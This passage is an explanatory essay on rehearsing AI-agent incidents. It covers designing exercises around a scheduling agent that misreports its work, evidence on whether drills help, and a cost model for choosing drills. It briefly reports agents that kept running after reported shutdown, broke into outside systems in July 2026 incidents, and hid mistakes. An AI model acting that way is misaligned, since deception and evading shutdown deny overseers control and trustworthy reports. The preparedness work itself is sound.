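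Players can also believe the premise too readily. Players invited to an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" will suspect the AI from the start. An invitation to an exercise about "disruption to appointments" gives less away. Planners could also prepare a second version in which the agent's account is accurate and an ordinary software fault has corrupted the bookings. If players know that either version is possible, they will have to examine the evidence.

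### When to use a real AI agent

A tabletop exercise doesn't need a working AI agent, because a controller can write its messages. Scripting the messages is cheaper and safer, and ensures that the failure happens on schedule. If planners want more realistic text, they can replay messages recorded from a real system.

A real agent is useful for answering technical questions, such as how long it takes to find and stop every running copy, whether an alert reaches the right person, or whether staff can withdraw the agent's access without disabling something else. A discussion can't answer these reliably because players tend to describe how the procedure should work. OpenAI, for example, found another copy of its research models running six days after it had reported them all shut down.

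The test environment should contain only invented data and have no internet connection or working passwords for outside systems. Someone should watch the agent throughout and be able to cut it off from outside the environment. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI in July 2026 both began in tests, so an organization that can't meet these conditions should use a written script instead.

Most organizations also have no reason to provoke dangerous behavior, and a real agent might behave safely during the exercise anyway. AI laboratories have more reason to study such behavior and are better equipped to do so. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) includes 20 simulated workplace scenarios in which agents can inspect a problem, cause harm or complete the task safely. A hospital group can time how quickly its staff stop the scheduling agent by using a test copy that is working normally.

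## When is it right to rehearse familiar failures?

An exercise about a deceptive AI agent takes time that staff could spend practicing for a phishing attack or a data leak. For many organizations, these familiar failures deserve that time, at least at first. They happen often, planners know roughly how much damage they do, and some of the skills staff practice should also help in emergencies nobody predicted.

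### Common failures and endless alternatives

Many organizations still handle ordinary attacks badly. In August 2026, CISA reported on a test in which its own hackers broke into a water facility and a government organization. The water facility quickly detected and blocked them, but the government organization failed to act on its security alerts (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). Staff who ignore existing alerts would probably also ignore one about a misbehaving agent, so more practice with ordinary attacks seems the right place for them to start.

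AI can also make old crimes easier. In the South Korean bank thefts, the hacker allegedly even asked an AI tool where to sell the data, according to Curi. But the banks were still dealing with stolen customer data, which they probably had a plan for.

Some security professionals think the debate about AI overlooks this work. After AI researchers briefed US senators in September 2026 on the dangers AI poses to humanity, the security practitioner Rob Lee complained in *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026) that nobody from cybersecurity or incident response was in the room. He wanted to bring the conversation back to "the work in front of us".

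Planners can also imagine far more novel failures than they can rehearse. If an organization holds four exercises a year, most of the novel failures it rehearses will never happen to it, and each wrong guess takes staff time. A phishing exercise carries little of this risk because the organization will almost certainly face some version of the attack.

### Which skills carry over

All-hazards planning is the usual answer to having too many possible emergencies. Planners identify the abilities that most emergencies require, practice those, and add special measures only where a particular hazard needs them. Israeli hospitals, for example, base their preparations on mass-casualty events and then adapt parts of them to specific hazards, such as by adding decontamination for a chemical release or isolation rooms for an infectious disease. As far as possible, staff report to the same place whatever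 has happened.

*Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012) examined whether hospitals that are ready for one kind of emergency are also ready for others. Experts scored 24 Israeli hospitals on a checklist of 490 items covering written plans, drills, staff knowledge and equipment. The rank correlations between scores for different emergencies were 0.46 to 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the hospitals ranked in the same order for each emergency.

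Drills were among the factors most consistently linked to overall readiness. The table shows how closely a hospital's score for training and drills on one emergency matched its overall readiness for each of the three emergencies.

| Training and drills for | Readiness for mass casualties | Readiness for a toxic release | Readiness for a biological event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
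| Toxic release | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Biological event | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

Equipment and written plans carried over to other emergencies less consistently. For example, a hospital's equipment and plans for a toxic release correlated with its readiness for a toxic release but not for the other two emergencies.

These figures don't show that a drill for one emergency improves the response to another. Adini and colleagues acknowledge that good leadership could produce both good drills and general readiness. Of the checklist's 490 items, 239 applied to every emergency, so some of the correlation may come from counting the same items more than once. The scores also measure preparation, not the quality of care in a disaster. In *Measuring healthcare preparedness*, a commentary on the results, US health officials Marcozzi and Lurie (2012) supported the all-hazards approach but described the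 science of preparedness as "in its infancy".

The skills most likely to carry over to an agentic failure are knowing whom to call, knowing who can order a shutdown, and restoring damaged records. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky say that cyber exercises have revealed reporting procedures that left out people inside and outside the organization. Adding the missing people to those procedures would help in almost any incident. For example, contact between Hugging Face and OpenAI finally explained the July break-in. West and Gologorsky also argue that realistic practice teaches teams to adapt to unfamiliar tactics, but they base this on experience rather than data.

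Some habits from familiar exercises could do harm in a novel incident. A team that has solved ten exercises by finding an intruder in the logs may be slower to suspect its own agent or to question whether the logs are accurate. OpenAI first responded to the break-in as a possible victim, which is consistent with this concern but doesn't show that earlier exercises were to blame.

### How good is the evidence that exercises work?

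People usually learn something from an exercise. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies of emergency exercises for health workers and found that participants knew procedures better and felt more confident afterward, and that organizations often discovered gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at real emergencies, so it was unclear whether the improvements lasted or led to a better response.

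The largest measured effects come from training for nurses. *Evaluating the effectiveness of disaster nursing programs based on Bloom's taxonomy* (Lee and Kim, 2026) combined 18 studies with control groups, eight of them randomized. Trained groups scored an average of 1.12 standard deviations higher than control groups (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.77). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained participant would score higher than about 87% of untrained ones.

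That effect is large, but it provides little evidence about exercises in organizations. Fourteen of the 18 studies used nursing students, and several of the programs were lectures or online courses. Only two of the eight randomized trials had a low risk of bias. Lee and Kim report that practical skills improved most, although they count only one study that assessed those skills separately. Another review, *Training Nurses for Disasters*, rated the certainty of its evidence as low to moderate.

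Studies of exercises themselves are weaker still:

- Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 relevant studies. Ten described a single exercise, and only two of the 15 gave adequate information on every quality criterion.
- Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies, one of them randomized. Ten measured what participants thought of the exercise and ten measured what they learned. Only two looked at behavior in real work afterwards, and three at results for the organization.

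By 2014 the United States had little systematic data for comparing preparedness programs, despite having spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, according to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (2014). Large emergencies are rare, and researchers can't arrange one to see which hospitals cope best.

Events in Manchester in 2017 happened to provide a test. On March 22, 108 health workers there took part in a tabletop exercise that used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. A week later, a live exercise tested the same plan with a simulated suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. On May 22, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

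In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed people who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester, and interviewed 21 people. Those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not, and described following the plan they had just practiced, adjusting it during the response and helping colleagues who had missed the exercises.

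Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence", which seems too generous for a voluntary survey of how prepared people felt. Staff who attend exercises may also differ from those who don't. But the accounts are specific enough to make some benefit likely.

The Manchester result is a good argument for rehearsing likely emergencies, but the exercise and the attack were too similar for it to be a good test of all-hazards planning. Participants often mentioned the similarity as a benefit. Prashanth and colleagues found one other study of later behavior, which reported that doctors in Sweden had taken on preparedness roles after a course. Neither study tested whether people who had practiced for one emergency did better in a different one.

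A flight simulator experiment tested this more directly. Ten airline pilots practiced engine and rudder failures in a mixed order, with changing details and little warning. Ten others practiced the same kinds of failure in long, predictable blocks. All 20 then flew a surprise scenario that combined these failures in a new way. The mixed-order group had taken longer to identify problems during practice, but understood and handled the surprise scenario better. The two groups did about equally well on an unrelated problem, a false airspeed reading.

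This evidence is modest because the study had only 20 pilots, and incident teams differ from cockpit crews. If the result applies to AI exercises, varied practice prepares people for new combinations of familiar problems but may not help with a different kind of problem. A security team could therefore get more from its fifth phishing exercise if the conditions changed without warning. For instance, the suspicious messages might come from the company's own AI sales agent. The team would still practice its normal procedure, but it would also have to notice when the procedure no longer fits.

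### Thirty years of "day after" scenarios

Another objection to novel scenarios is that the people who write them often want to persuade somebody. In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026) makes this criticism of the AI companies' planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. He says they have copied a script that US cybersecurity policy has followed for thirty years. In that script, disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens it into acting sooner. News organizations then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried about it.

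RAND's "Day After" exercises take their name from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND used the name for a planning method and a series of cyber war games, and still uses it for its AGI exercises. In a scenario from a 1996 RAND study, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbors and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson says cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

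Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important and that some war games are serious research. He objects that a company can use a scenario as marketing, in this case aimed at Congress. Curi gives some support for this, since the executives' planning focuses mainly on educating lawmakers. OpenAI says it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, but this answers only part of the criticism, because a scenario can be good marketing even if the company calls it merely possible.

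A company's motive for describing a disaster doesn't affect how likely the disaster is, just as houses burn down even though insurers profit from the fear of fire. Agentic incidents have also now happened, at OpenAI and AISI among others, and their records are much better evidence than a scenario.

The incidents don't confirm the companies' most dramatic scenarios. Nobody died, and no city lost its power or water. Citing the break-in as proof that a swarm of agents will soon cause a national blackout would be the mistake Lawson describes. The cyber-catastrophes he criticizes mostly had human attackers and are now as familiar as phishing, so he isn't arguing for familiar scenarios over novel ones.

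Planners can guard against the problem by looking at who attends an exercise and what happens afterwards. If the players are the staff who would have to stop an agent, and each leaves with something to fix, the exercise is useful even if its scenario never happens. If the audience is mainly legislators and the only result is a call for new laws, Lawson's suspicion is reasonable.

### Comparing one more drill with a first one

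The choice is rarely between preparing only for familiar failures and preparing only for novel ones. An organization usually has to decide what to do with its next exercise, so it should compare the extra benefit of each option. The expected saving in a year is:

saving = failures expected per year × loss from each failure × share of the loss that the drill prevents

Suppose a company has already held four phishing drills. For the same cost, it could hold either a fifth or its first drill on an agent that hides its mistakes. The numbers in this example are invented.

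| | Fifth drill on the familiar failure | First drill on the novel failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected per year | 2 | 0.02 (a 2% chance) |
| Loss from each failure | $1 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss per year | $2 million | $1 million |
| Share of the loss prevented | 1% | 5% |
| Saving per year | $20,000 | $50,000 |

Phishing costs the company twice as much as a deceptive agent in an average year, but a drill for the deceptive agent saves more. This is because four drills have already dealt with most of the obvious weaknesses in the company's response to phishing, and nobody has yet looked for weaknesses in its response to a deceptive agent.

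The answer depends on the 2% estimate, which is little more than a guess. The two drills are equally valuable when the chance of the novel failure is 0.8% a year, or one failure every 125 years, because 0.008 × $50 million × 0.05 = $20,000. The planner therefore only needs to judge whether the true figure is above or below 0.8%. Even that may be hard, because the wording of a question can easily change people's estimates.

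The 5% is just as uncertain, because none of the research on exercises measures the share of losses that a drill prevents. This table gives the yearly saving from the novel drill under other assumptions. The fifth phishing drill is better wherever that saving is below $20,000.

| Chance of the novel failure | Drill prevents 1% | Drill prevents 2% | Drill prevents 5% | Drill prevents 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
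| 0.5% | $2,500 | $5,000 | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| 0.8% | $4,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 4% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Uncertainty about the novel drill's effect counts against it only if it lowers the average effect. If the drill is equally likely to prevent 10% of the loss or none of it, the average is still 5% and the expected saving is still $50,000. But suppose the drill will prevent either 5% of the loss or nothing. If the failure has a 2% chance of happening, the drill needs a 40% chance of working to match the phishing drill.

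A drill might be useless because the company rehearsed the wrong version of the failure. Suppose the 2% covers ten equally likely kinds of deceptive agent, and the drill helps with only one. The saving falls to $5,000, far less than the phishing drill saves. If the drill also prevents 2% of the loss from the other nine kinds, the saving rises to $23,000, slightly more than the phishing drill saves. A scenario that teaches a general skill, such as checking an agent's report against an independent record, is therefore a safer choice than one that depends on an unusual plot.

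The same calculation can include the all-hazards argument. If the fifth phishing drill also prevented 3% of the loss from the novel failure, it would save another $30,000 and the two drills would be equally valuable. That seems optimistic for a fifth drill, because staff probably learned in the first few drills whom to call and who can order a shutdown, so later drills teach less general skill too.

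A company that has never practiced for phishing should start there. Suppose its first five phishing drills prevent 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of the loss, saving $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000. With time for four drills, the company should hold three on phishing and one on the deceptive agent, because the agent drill saves $50,000 and a fourth phishing drill would save $40,000.

Real drills also differ in cost. If the fifth phishing drill costs $10,000 because the scenario already exists, and the novel one costs $40,000, each has a net benefit of $10,000 in the first year. The novel drill would cost less to repeat, though.

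Averages can understate the danger of rare disasters. A company might survive fifty losses of $1 million but go bankrupt after a single loss of $50 million, so it has reason to give the novel failure extra weight. The calculation also counts only the company's own losses. Hugging Face, Modal and JFrog all had to deal with what OpenAI's agents did, and an AI laboratory that ignores such harm to others will hold too few exercises on the failures that cause it.

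When the numbers are this uncertain, the company could hold a two-hour tabletop discussion before paying for a full drill. If the participants already know who can stop the agent and how to check its records, a full drill would probably prevent less than 5% of the loss, and the fifth phishing drill may be the better choice. If none of them knows either, the full drill is probably worth more than the planner assumed.
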